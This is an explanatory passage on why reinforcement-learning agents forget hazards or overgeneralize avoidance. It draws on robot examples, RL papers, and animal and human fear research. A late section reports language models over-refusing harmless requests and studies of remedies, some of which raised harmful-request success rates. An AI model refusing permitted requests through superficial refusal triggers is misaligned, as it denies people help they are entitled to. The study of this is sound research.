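A *replay buffer* is meant to do this by storing past experience so that training can mix old samples with new ones. But buffers usually have a limited size and discard the oldest samples first. If the buffer holds 1,000 trips, the robot's last record of the leak disappears after 1,000 trips elsewhere. An unlimited buffer keeps every record, but those of the leak become a smaller share of the samples as the robot makes more trips elsewhere. If 100 of the robot's first 100,000 trips went through the leak, a training batch of 32 random trips would include one of them about once in 32 batches.

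### The Sisyphean curse

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) names the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push the same boulder uphill for ever. It compares the problem to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to hit them.

Adventure Seeker is a toy environment built to show an agent forgetting a hazard that is still there. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise, and the reward equals the position. Going past either end is a fatal fall. A good player climbs near the top and steps back whenever it gets too close to the edge. A deep Q-network quickly learned to do this, but with more training it began always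 moving right and fell off. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the same kind of network kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the "fear radius". After each catastrophe, the program puts the states from the last few steps into a danger store and never discards them. Earlier states go into a safe store. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both stores. The Q-network then learns from a modified target:

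target = reward + best value estimate in the next state − λ × predicted danger of the next state

Suppose the corridor entrance has a best value estimate of 10 and a predicted danger of 0.3, and λ is 20. With no immediate reward, the target for driving up to the entrance is 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, which is less than the detour's value of 6. The robot therefore gets a penalty as it approaches the leak, before it slips again.

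This works only if the warning comes early enough. In Cart-Pole, a fear radius of 5 sometimes produced a network that predicted danger only when the pole was already certain to fall. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Such agents also did far better than ordinary ones in Cart-Pole. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, they scored higher than ordinary agents. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids but about as many in Seaquest. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never scored within the time limit. Higher scores in these games are therefore not evidence of better memory for hazards, and may partly reflect the extra guidance from the fear penalty.

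Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the fear penalty can make an agent lose. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the policy with the highest reward is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Fear penalties then lower that policy's score by at most λε per step. The policy with the highest score after penalties must score at least as well, so its real reward is at most λε per step below the maximum. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

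The bound guarantees little when a risk is worth taking. The best route for the delivery robot may run through a corridor with a 2% slip rate. If the robot spends 10% of its time there and λ is 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the bound allows a loss of 4 per step when the largest possible reward is 1. A second theorem shows that losses from errors in the fear network shrink as the network gets more data, but an agent collects no new data about the places it avoids.

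### Learning switched on and off

The evidence so far doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that agents repeat accidents because they choose partly at random. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested this with an agent that had mastered the video game Pong. Entering one zone of the screen counted as a catastrophe. A program blocked every attempt to enter it, and the experimenters counted the attempts. They switched off the agent's learning, its randomness, or both.

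| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Partly random | 0.012 |
| On | Always the most likely action | 0.079 |
| Off | Partly random | 0.003 |
| Off | Always the most likely action | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning didn't reduce the attempts, so forgetting explains them better than randomness does. While learning continued, the probability of a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Freezing an agent therefore fixes its behavior as it is at that moment, which may be during a lapse. A builder who wants to freeze an agent should test that copy first.

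### Keeping accidents in a separate store

Replaying accidents more often has not worked well. Without a fear network, Lipton and colleagues tried sampling catastrophic states more often and saw no improvement. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), an agent still crashed after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some attempts from situations that had ended badly made it move more cautiously but didn't raise its average reward.

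*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, from October 2026, trains a safety critic, a separate model of danger, for a four-legged robot. It stores safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of every batch from each, so the critic keeps training on falls after they have become rare. The main experiments compared the whole method with an ordinary PPO agent and with one that had a different safety filter, and a separate test varied how far ahead the critic looks. These experiments don't show how much the separate buffers contributed.

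Such stores can make avoidance persist. Suppose one stretch of corridor floor fills the danger store, and after the repair the robot crosses it so often that it makes up 10% of the safe store. With equal sampling from both, the most accurate prediction for that stretch is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91% danger

Even if the safe store contained nothing else, the prediction would be 50%. More clear trips could not lower it unless the builder corrected for the sampling or removed old entries.

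*SAC-Loco* (2025) stores what a walking robot sensed in the 150 steps before each failure and trains a recovery policy from those situations. It then restarts the simulation in each situation and labels it by whether the robot recovers. Repeating the restarts and labeling could clear outdated alarms, provided that the simulator includes the repair. *Self-ReSET* (2026) builds a similar store for a language model. A monitoring program saves the beginnings of the model's own unsafe reasoning, and the model is then trained to recover from them.

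### How long to keep old experience

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice of buffer size as an "interference-forgetting dilemma". In the test, an agent first learned that one goal was worth 4 and another 2. The experimenters then cut the better goal's reward to 1 and let the agent train only near that goal. A large buffer still held many samples with the old reward, which interfered with the new ones. A small buffer soon lost those samples, along with everything the agent had recorded about the rest of the map.

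Their solution is a buffer that deletes old samples only near each new one. Agents using it adapted to the change and still knew the rest of the map. With this buffer, the delivery robot would keep its records of the leak for as long as it stayed away, and records of safe trips after the repair would gradually replace them. The buffer protects against forgetting and lets the robot correct the lesson if it returns, but doesn't make it return.

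Old experience can also make an agent take too many risks. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a robot car whose rear tyres lose grip. If the car continues to train on records from before the change, it may keep taking corners too fast. By contrast, *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) found that emptying the replay buffer after an object disappeared made a model's predictions about that object much worse.

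How long to keep records therefore depends on whether old conditions return. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a sample's age is a useful guide to whether to keep it when changes are permanent, but less useful when changes recur. If the pipe leaks every winter, last winter's slips are more relevant in December than the clear trips from August.

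### Fear memories with a threshold

A builder can also keep the memory of harm outside the weights that later training changes. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), the agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping off it ended the attempt without any penalty. A separate memory network learned from 38 short image sequences that approached the danger and 38 that didn't. The agent lost reward whenever the similarity between its last few views and the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold.

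Suppose the leaky corridor scores 0.7 for resemblance in dim light and a dry corridor scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.25 makes the robot avoid both, while 0.95 lets it drive into the leak. With a threshold of 0.6, it avoids only the leaky one, but a builder can find that value only by testing both safe and dangerous places.

The experiment is weak evidence for this trade-off. Attempts lasted 129 steps on average at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60 and 108 at 0.95, compared with 115 for an agent without fear. Longer attempts suggest fewer fatal steps, but Sanchez and colleagues had expected the longest attempts at the lowest threshold. The average reward was also close to zero in every condition, so none of the agents learned the task.

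*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) tested memories that can form after a single painful event. The agents' weights never changed after deployment, so catastrophic forgetting couldn't occur, and a separate memory recorded which activities had triggered pain. In a simulated fleet, each machine had one kind of work that it couldn't tolerate, and a third incident destroyed it. Machines with a pain signal and a lasting memory were destroyed in 15% of cases, compared with 53% for those with a pain signal but no lasting memory. In a simulated care robot, however, memory shortened the working life by 34 months out of 323. That robot could read the strain of every task at once, so it didn't need the memory. A lasting memory is therefore most useful when an agent can detect harm only by suffering it.

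### Counting repeat accidents

To test for forgetting, an evaluator leaves the hazard in place after the agent has learned to avoid it, lets training continue, and counts accidents in successive blocks of trips. Some accidents will come from exploration. If the robot enters the leaky corridor by chance on 2.5% of trips and slips on 14% of those, it will slip about 3.5 times per 1,000 trips even if it forgets nothing. To measure this baseline, the evaluator runs a copy of the agent that explores in the same way but has its learning switched off, as in the Pong experiment.

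Forgetting comes in bursts, so the evaluator should report the worst stretch of trials as well as the average. The test must also be long. If a robot forgets once in 10,000 trips on average, a test of 1,000 trips will miss it about nine times in ten. For severe hazards, the evaluator can block the dangerous action and count attempts, but shouldn't let the agent learn from being blocked, since that would remind it of the danger.

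Training on a new task is particularly likely to make an agent forget a hazard. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained them on a second lake with holes in different places. The agents could tell which lake they were on. Back on the first lake, they still preferred a safe move in 88% of the dangerous cells, but only 10% of their runs were safe. Forgetting a single cell on the usual route is enough to make a run unsafe, so an average over cells can hide the problem.

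The method first computes a range of weights within which the agent's preferred action is safe in every listed dangerous cell, then keeps the weights inside that range during all later training. Every run on the first lake stayed safe, and the agents still mastered the second. The method requires a complete list of dangerous actions, and it would also keep the agents away from a hole that had since frozen over.

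Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, gave a robot arm a series of household tasks near a coffee mug that it had to avoid tipping. The rule about the mug never changed, but an agent trained with constrained policy optimization broke it much more often when the task changed, and again when an earlier task returned. A second agent avoided these jumps in violations. Its training method discouraged changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks and subtracted harm from the reward. However, it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for the first agent, so the evaluator should also record how many tasks the agent completes.

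### Scoring both errors together

If a test checks only for forgetting, a builder can pass it by making the robot avoid the corridor forever. To prevent this, an evaluator can train one robot, copy it, and repair the leaking pipe for only half of the copies. If the corridor is worth 3 during the leak and 10 after the repair, and the detour is worth 6, there are four possible results.

| | Robot avoids the corridor | Robot uses the corridor |
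|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Correct avoidance: no loss | Forgetting: 3 points lost per trip |
| **Hazard gone** | Persistence: 4 points lost per trip | Recovery: no loss |

Suppose a permanent danger store cuts use of the leaky corridor from 20% of trips to 2%, but raises avoidance of the repaired corridor from 30% to 90%. With the store, the robot scores 0.54 points more per trip while the pipe leaks and 2.4 points less per trip after the repair. The store is therefore worth having only if the pipe leaks more than about 82% of the time. If a slip could destroy the robot, forgetting the leak would do far more harm, and the store might be worth having even for a rare leak.

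The copies behave alike at first, because none can detect whether the plumber came. Making them all more cautious reduces forgetting and increases persistence by the same number of trips. To reduce both errors, a robot needs information that differs between the two buildings, such as a camera image of the floor or a trip through the corridor.

### Why animal avoidance is harder to overwrite

Solomon's dogs kept jumping long after the last shock, and most of the rats that received one mild shock in a dark compartment still avoided it two months later. Neither needed regular shocks to keep avoiding the hazard. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) mentions one proposed reason, which is that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, reduces forgetting by replaying past experience. A replay buffer is a rough artificial counterpart.

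The comparison is limited because some of those rats may have forgotten the shock over the following months, whereas a network loses what it learned only when further training changes the weights that store it. An animal can also retain what it learned after the behaviour has faded, as in the Wistar-Kyoto rats whose avoidance came back at the start of the next session. A network that has overwritten its estimate has no other copy unless its builder saved one.

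Animals also get warnings that many robots lack. Maass points to patients who have lost feeling in a joint and keep putting weight on it after injuring it, while people with normal sensation may protect such a joint for decades. Some lasting caution may depend on pain that returns before serious damage occurs. A slipping robot gets a comparable warning only if it has a sensor or a fear network that responds before it falls.

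## Testing whether avoidance spreads to safe situations

After slipping in one corridor, a robot may start avoiding corridors it has never entered. A *generalization gradient* shows how far such a learned response spreads by plotting its strength against how closely each new situation resembles the one where it was learned. *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients* describes an early example in which Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a key of one colour and then offered them keys of other colours. The more a colour resembled the original, the more often the pigeons pecked.

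An agent with a steep gradient avoids the harmful situation and the situations most like it, while an agent with a flat gradient also avoids situations that have little in common with the harmful one.

### Fear of rings in people with anxiety

Much of the human evidence comes from an experiment by Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010), which compared 19 people with panic disorder to 19 healthy people. A screen showed ten rings, from 2.0 to 4.7 inches across. For half of the participants, the largest ring often came with a shock to the wrist and the smallest never did. For the other half, the reverse was true. The eight rings in between were always safe. People startle more when they are afraid, so the researchers played bursts of noise and used electrodes under one eye to measure how strongly participants blinked.

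Both groups learned to fear the danger ring about equally. In the healthy group, fear fell steeply as the rings differed more in size, and spread only to the two closest rings. In the patients, it fell almost in a straight line and spread to the six closest, so a patient shocked with the 4.7-inch ring would typically still show a heightened startle at a ring of 2.9 inches. The number of rings depends on the cut-off for statistical significance, so it is unreliable with 19 people per group, but the shapes of the two gradients also differed significantly.

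Results are mixed for generalized anxiety disorder, which involves persistent worry about many things. *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear*, by Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues, reported flatter gradients in 22 patients than in 26 healthy people. Ten of the patients also had social anxiety disorder, and when they were excluded the difference in startle was no longer significant, perhaps because only 12 patients remained. *Gradients of fear* cites a study by Greenberg and colleagues that found no overgeneralization in this disorder.

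Different measures can also give different results within one experiment. *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks* (Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli, 2019) used virtual rooms instead of rings. In the 21 people with panic attacks, reported anxiety spread more widely than in the 22 healthy people, but bodily responses did not.

*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) pooled 16 studies and found that fear generalized more widely in 439 people with anxiety-related disorders than in 428 comparison participants. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* calls the difference found by such analyses "modest but consistent".

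Among healthy people, however, the gradient may not indicate who is more anxious. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* (Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of turning a gradient into a single score. In samples of 1,175 and 256 healthy people, none of the scores was related to anxiety traits. The scores were noisy, especially those based on skin conductance, and noise weakens correlations. But a sample of 1,175 is usually large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1, so any link hidden by the noise was probably weak.

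### Avoiding safe look-alikes at a price

The ring experiment measured only the spread of fear, because people in it couldn't avoid anything. The virtual farmer task also measures the spread of avoidance. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes the original version by van Meurs and colleagues, which used rings as the warning shapes and made a successful harvest less likely on the long, safe route. Fear and avoidance both spread to the safe rings, so people gave up harvests to avoid shocks that would never have come.

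In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, 58 patients and 77 healthy people made 90 such choices each. People who expected shocks from more of the safe rings also tended to avoid more of them, with a correlation of 0.42. These expectations accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far avoidance spread, so an evaluator shouldn't infer an agent's behaviour from its risk estimates alone. Neither anxiety trait in the study's title predicted how far avoidance spread.

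An agent may also avoid a look-alike because it gives too much weight to harm in general. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, gave people 200 choices between two options. One paid out more often but sometimes played an unpleasant scream. In online samples of about 370 and 630 people, those who felt more anxious during the task chose this option slightly less often, and in the first sample this reduced their winnings. In a reinforcement learning model, the difference came from greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward. The task had no look-alikes, so generalization couldn't explain the result. A robot whose builder set the penalty for a slip too high would avoid risky corridors whatever their tiles looked like.

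### One slip, two corridors

Computing estimates from shared weights, called *function approximation*, can make a robot forget a leak, and it can also spread the robot's avoidance. Suppose two corridors have the same type of floor. The robot again estimates each corridor by adding a shared weight, this time for the floor type, to the corridor's own weight. Both estimates start at 5 + 5 = 10.

The robot slips on its first trip through corridor A. The prediction error is −40 − 10 = −50. With a step size of 0.1, each weight behind the estimate for A falls by 5. The new estimates are

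corridor A: 0 + 0 = 0

corridor B: 0 + 5 = 5

The detour is worth 6, so the robot now avoids both corridors, although it has never entered B. If each corridor had its own table entry, B's estimate would have stayed at 10. If B is dry and worth 10, one clear trip would raise B's estimate to 6 and a second would raise it to 6.8, but the robot doesn't make those trips.

With more features, avoidance spreads by degrees, and is stronger in corridors that share more features with the one where the robot slipped. Suppose the robot describes every corridor by four features, such as floor type, lighting, width and slope. Each feature contributes 2.5 to the estimate, and the step size is 0.05. The table shows the estimates after one slip, for the usual penalty and for one twice as large.

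| Features shared with the accident corridor | Estimate after a slip scored −40 | Estimate after a slip scored −80 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

After the milder slip, the robot avoids corridors that share at least two features with the accident corridor, but after the worse slip it avoids any corridor that shares at least one. It avoids the accident corridor itself in both cases, so a test there wouldn't reveal the difference.

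Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect of severity in people. They paired a tone with a strong unpleasant stimulus for one group and a weak one for another, then played new tones. Both groups learned to fear the original tone equally well, but arousal spread much more widely to the new tones in the group with the strong stimulus. This only partly matches the robot, because a larger penalty also lowers the robot's estimate for the accident corridor itself.

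Neural networks learn their own features, so a builder can't consult a list to see which features two corridors share. In the island experiment, for example, early falls into the water lowered the network's value estimates even for inland cells.

### Rules that nothing contradicts

Random exploration would eventually correct the estimate for corridor B, but it can't correct every overbroad rule. Suppose corridors have grey or white tiles and are level or sloping. The robot slips only in grey, sloping corridors, which are worth 0, and the others are worth 10. If the robot keeps one estimate for each tile colour, it may learn to avoid grey tiles altogether.

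The robot then stops slipping, and every trip it makes is consistent with its rule. If the four kinds of corridor are equally common, it needlessly loses 4 points on one trip in four. Even if it sometimes explores grey corridors at random, half of those trips will be worth 0 and half 10, so its estimate for grey tiles will settle around 5, which is still below the detour's 6. To avoid the needless loss, the robot would have to take the slope into account as well.

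The psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis call this kind of stable false belief a *learning trap*. In their experiments, people adopted an overly simple rule about what to avoid, and their avoidance kept them from discovering the exceptions. Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention, which leads people to ignore a feature they need to recognise the exceptions. Experience usually corrects a rule that is too narrow. If the robot avoided only grey, sloping corridors with blue doors, it would soon slip behind a door of another colour.

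Avoidance may also spread to safe situations in chronic pain. According to *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, people can come to avoid movements that resemble a painful one, and so don't learn that those movements are safe.

### When broad caution is right

Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) give the standard defence of wide generalization. They argue that for an animal or person, mistaking something dangerous for something safe does more harm than a false alarm, so broad caution is worthwhile even if most of the alarms are false.

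The corridor example shows how far this argument can go. Suppose dry corridors never cause a slip and leaky ones cause a slip on 20% of trips. The robot reaches an unfamiliar grey corridor, and q is the chance that it leaks. The chance of slipping is 0.2q, which exceeds the 8% threshold when q is above 40%. Now suppose a slip loses 400 points instead of 40. The corridor's value is then

10(1 − p) − 400p = 10 − 410p

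which falls below 6 when p is greater than about 1%, or when q is greater than about 5%. For a single trip, the robot would be right to avoid a group of corridors even if nearly 95% of them were dry.

The answer changes if the robot will need the same corridor again. Suppose it has 1,000 deliveries to make and would leave the corridor for good after its first slip. If the corridor leaks, the robot makes four clear trips on average before it slips. It gains 4 points over the detour on each of these, then loses 406 on the slip, for a total loss of 390. If the corridor is dry, it gains 4,000 points. Trying the corridor pays off when

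4,000(1 − q) > 390q

which is true whenever q is below about 91%. So with the same penalty, the robot should stay out at a 5% chance of a leak if it will pass only once, but go in at a 90% chance if it can use what it learns a thousand times.

Broad avoidance is therefore easiest to defend when the agent won't face the choice again or can't recover from the harm. It is also defensible when an accident would hurt someone else, since a robot shouldn't test a floor by risking injury to a passer-by. An evaluator has to check whether any of these conditions holds before calling a flat gradient a fault.

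### Building a set of probes

To measure how far avoidance spreads, an evaluator trains a robot until it avoids one leaky corridor, then offers it other corridors that range from nearly identical to unrelated. These should include safe corridors that look like the leaky one and dangerous corridors that look different. The detour around a safe corridor must be worse for the robot than going through it, because otherwise the robot would lose nothing by avoiding it.

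The table shows invented results for two robots.

| Probe | True slip rate | Better choice | Robot A avoids it | Robot B avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accident corridor (grey tiles, leak) | 20% | Detour | 98% | 98% |
| Another grey corridor with a leak | 20% | Detour | 95% | 90% |
| Grey corridor, dry | 1% | Corridor | 90% | 15% |
| White corridor with a leak | 20% | Detour | 10% | 85% |
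| White corridor, dry | 1% | Corridor | 5% | 5% |

Robot A has learned to avoid grey tiles, and robot B has learned to avoid water. Their behavior differs clearly in the dry grey corridor and the leaky white one. The robots would look almost the same if they were tested with only the first two probes and the last one.

The evaluator should then plot avoidance against true risk. Robot B avoids the dangerous corridors 91% of the time on average and the safe ones 10% of the time. Robot A's figures are 68% for the dangerous corridors and 48% for the safe ones. A plot against similarity alone could make robot A look healthy, because it avoids the corridors that look most like the accident corridor and uses the ones that look least like it.

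Further probes with slip rates of 4%, 7%, 9% and 12% would show where avoidance begins. Ideally, a robot would never avoid slip rates below 8% and always avoid those above it. If it starts avoiding at 2% whatever the tiles look like, it either gives harm too much weight or overestimates risk everywhere. If it does so only on grey tiles, its avoidance has spread because of how the tiles look.

The test also needs controls. In the farmer task, the researchers subtract responses to a triangle that looks nothing like the danger ring, to remove any general tendency to avoid. The unrelated white corridor and a copy of the robot that never had the accident serve the same purpose here. The robot can learn from each probe trip, so the evaluator should switch off learning during the probes or use a fresh copy for each one. Stegmann and colleagues checked whether people's scores in one half of the test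 agreed with those in the other. The same check on a robot would show whether the evaluator needs more trials.

The robot must also be able to tell the corridors apart. If its sensors can't detect water, avoiding both the dry grey corridor and the leaky one may be reasonable.

### Harmless words that language models refuse

Developers teach language models to decline harmful requests partly by training them on such requests paired with refusals. The models then often refuse harmless requests too, which is called *over-refusal*. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) attributes this to *refusal triggers*, the harmless wording that accompanies harmful intent in the training examples. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", which training can also link to refusal.

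To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions at three levels, each less like the original. The table shows how often two small models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training that also included ordinary harmless examples.

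| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Reworded, same content | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| One detail dropped | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Several details dropped | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

This is a generalization gradient for refusal. The Llama 3 column is the clearer evidence because that model, a version modified to refuse less, rarely refused any of these requests before training. Llama 2 refused the vaguer requests less often even before training, which explains part of its decline.

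Xue and colleagues also looked at the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They trained Llama 2 only on harmful requests paired with refusals, then gave it everyday prompts from a benchmark called Koala. For each prompt, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 refusal triggers with the most similar hidden states. Prompts the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than prompts it answered were. This comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and it doesn't by itself show that the similarity caused the refusals.

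Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 made from the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala fell from 57% to 21%, still above the 5% it had before any safety training. Its refusal rate on grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. However, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench succeeded 8% of the time, up from 1.4%.

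The 248 examples had to resemble the harmful requests closely. When Xue and colleagues used the versions with one or several details removed, refusals on Koala stayed at 55% and 60%. The corridor model behaves the same way. An accident-free trip over white tiles doesn't change the weight for grey ones, so safe experience is most useful when it comes from places that share features with the accident.

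### Teaching a model to tell harmful requests from look-alikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains over-refusal with mathematics close to that of the two corridors. Training a model on one prompt changes its response to another roughly in proportion to how much the two responses depend on the same weights. The estimates for corridors A and B each depended on two weights, one of which they shared, so when the estimate for A fell by 10, the estimate for B fell by 5. Lu and colleagues found a large overlap in weights between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes such as "How to kill a python process". The overlap stayed large throughout ordinary safety training, and refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together.

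Lu and colleagues' remedy adds a stage of *contrastive learning* before safety training, in which the model learns to give examples of the same kind similar internal representations and examples of different kinds dissimilar ones. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes for this stage, and left the model's later layers unchanged. They then trained the model in the usual way to refuse harmful prompts.

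On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% after this treatment, compared with 34% after ordinary safety training. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Adding the same 250 look-alikes, with helpful answers, to the ordinary safety training raised the OR-Bench figure only to 53%. This suggests that separating the two kinds of prompt helps more than including the look-alikes alone, although the contrastive stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts. However, an automated judge preferred the treated model's general answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time.

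*Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that people who learned to tell similar stimuli apart avoided harmless ones less.

The wording of the refusals also affects how far avoidance spreads. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in the training data into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on both parts and another on the reasons alone. The first copy refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the second gave instructions. Both refused to explain how to blow up a house. Kim and Kim argue that the stock phrase encourages a model to rely on superficial cues in the request. A model trained on reasons that named the specific harmful act answered 80% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with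 66% for one trained on vague reasons. An agent's notes about its own failures may likewise lead it to avoid safe situations if they leave out the cause.

The table compares the three remedies with standard safety training. The models and prompts differ between rows, so the rows don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Examples made from refusal triggers (Xue and colleagues) | 43% → 79% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
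| Contrastive stage (Lu and colleagues) | 34% → 71% | 5% → 6% |
| Reasons without stock phrases (Kim and Kim) | 39% → 71% | 2% → 6% |

Kim and Kim also tested a second set of harmful requests, and the success rate on these stayed at 2%. All three studies used small open models, so their figures may not apply to leading systems. A fair test of any model should also include harmful requests in innocent wording, the counterpart of the leaky white corridor. Otherwise, a model that ignores alarming words could pass.

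Over-refusal resembles the robot's overgeneralization, but it doesn't prevent its own correction. In the training described so far, the model experiences no bad outcomes, and developers choose the examples. Refusing a harmless request therefore doesn't remove similar requests from the training data, and developers can correct over-refusal by adding better examples, without making the model try anything it avoids.

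Reinforcement learning makes the language model's case more like the robot's, because the model then learns from its own responses. If it always refuses a certain kind of harmless request, it never produces the answer that would earn a reward, just as the robot never enters corridor B. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with general harmless examples, Llama 3's refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 67%. With examples made from refusal triggers, it rose only to 18%.

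## Testing whether a safety habit prevents anything

An evaluator can tell when a robot avoids a safe corridor because the detour shows in its routes, but a useless precaution is harder to notice. A robot that sounds its horn before every trip through a dry corridor still takes the best route, arrives on time and doesn't slip, so its record looks the same as it would if the horn were preventing falls.

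### Pigeons with rituals

The classic study of useless habits is Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a distinct ritual. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived and so did it more often, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food came.

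Such a habit could be very hard to lose. One bird began hopping from side to side while food arrived once a minute. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the food, the hopping returned. He then extinguished the habit again, and when he restarted the food a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what four pigeons did in each second between free feedings. In the first few sessions, three of the birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. This was also what they were most often doing when food came, so if accidental reward strengthens behavior, as Skinner claimed, they should have done it more and more. Instead they abruptly stopped and began pecking at the wall. Pigeons eat by pecking, so the birds seemed to be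 anticipating food. They also circled or flapped their wings, but mostly soon after a feeding, when no more food was due. Accidental reward explains these movements poorly, because food rarely arrived during them.

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports a later experiment in which four pigeons behaved almost identically. They stepped and bobbed along the wall that held the food hopper, and never pecked it. If the rituals had arisen by chance, the birds should have differed more. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the rituals probably grow out of the way pigeons normally look for food, although rewards could modify them within limits. Skinner stood by his original observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he was "quite sure" of it and had repeated it many times (quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). But the dispute is mainly about what causes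 the rituals, and repeating the demonstration doesn't settle that.

A robot has no inborn feeding movements, so accidental reward might explain its habits better than it explains the pigeons'. Comparing individuals is still a useful check. If ten copies of a robot, trained from different random starts, all sound their horns, the cause is probably something they share, such as the reward or the building, whereas chance is more likely if one sounds its horn and another flashes its lights.

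### Precautions in the clinic

Skinner's pigeons were getting food, not avoiding harm. Most evidence on precautions against harm comes from anxiety research. *Exposure to exposure*, a paper on training therapists, gives the usual account of safety behaviours, which is that a precaution prevents patients from learning whether anything bad would have happened without it and leaves them with the feeling of a near miss. This is the protection from extinction that Lovibond's group found in people who could still press a button after the shocks had ended.

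*Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* tested the idea on 68 students, some of whom could take a precaution against something harmless. Their belief in the threat persisted, while it declined in the students who could not take the precaution. A second analysis added two earlier experiments, for a total of 213 people, and found that about a quarter of those who had taken the precaution believed in the threat more strongly than before. Missing evidence alone can't strengthen a belief, so perhaps some people treat their own precaution as a sign of danger.

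Researchers disagree about whether precautions always hinder recovery. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, call the research mixed, but conclude that safety behaviours tend to interfere with treatment and advise therapists to phase them out. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes one study in which children who took precautions during treatment, such as checking for exits, improved less. However, children whose anxiety is harder to treat may also take more precautions, so the precautions may not be the reason they improved less.

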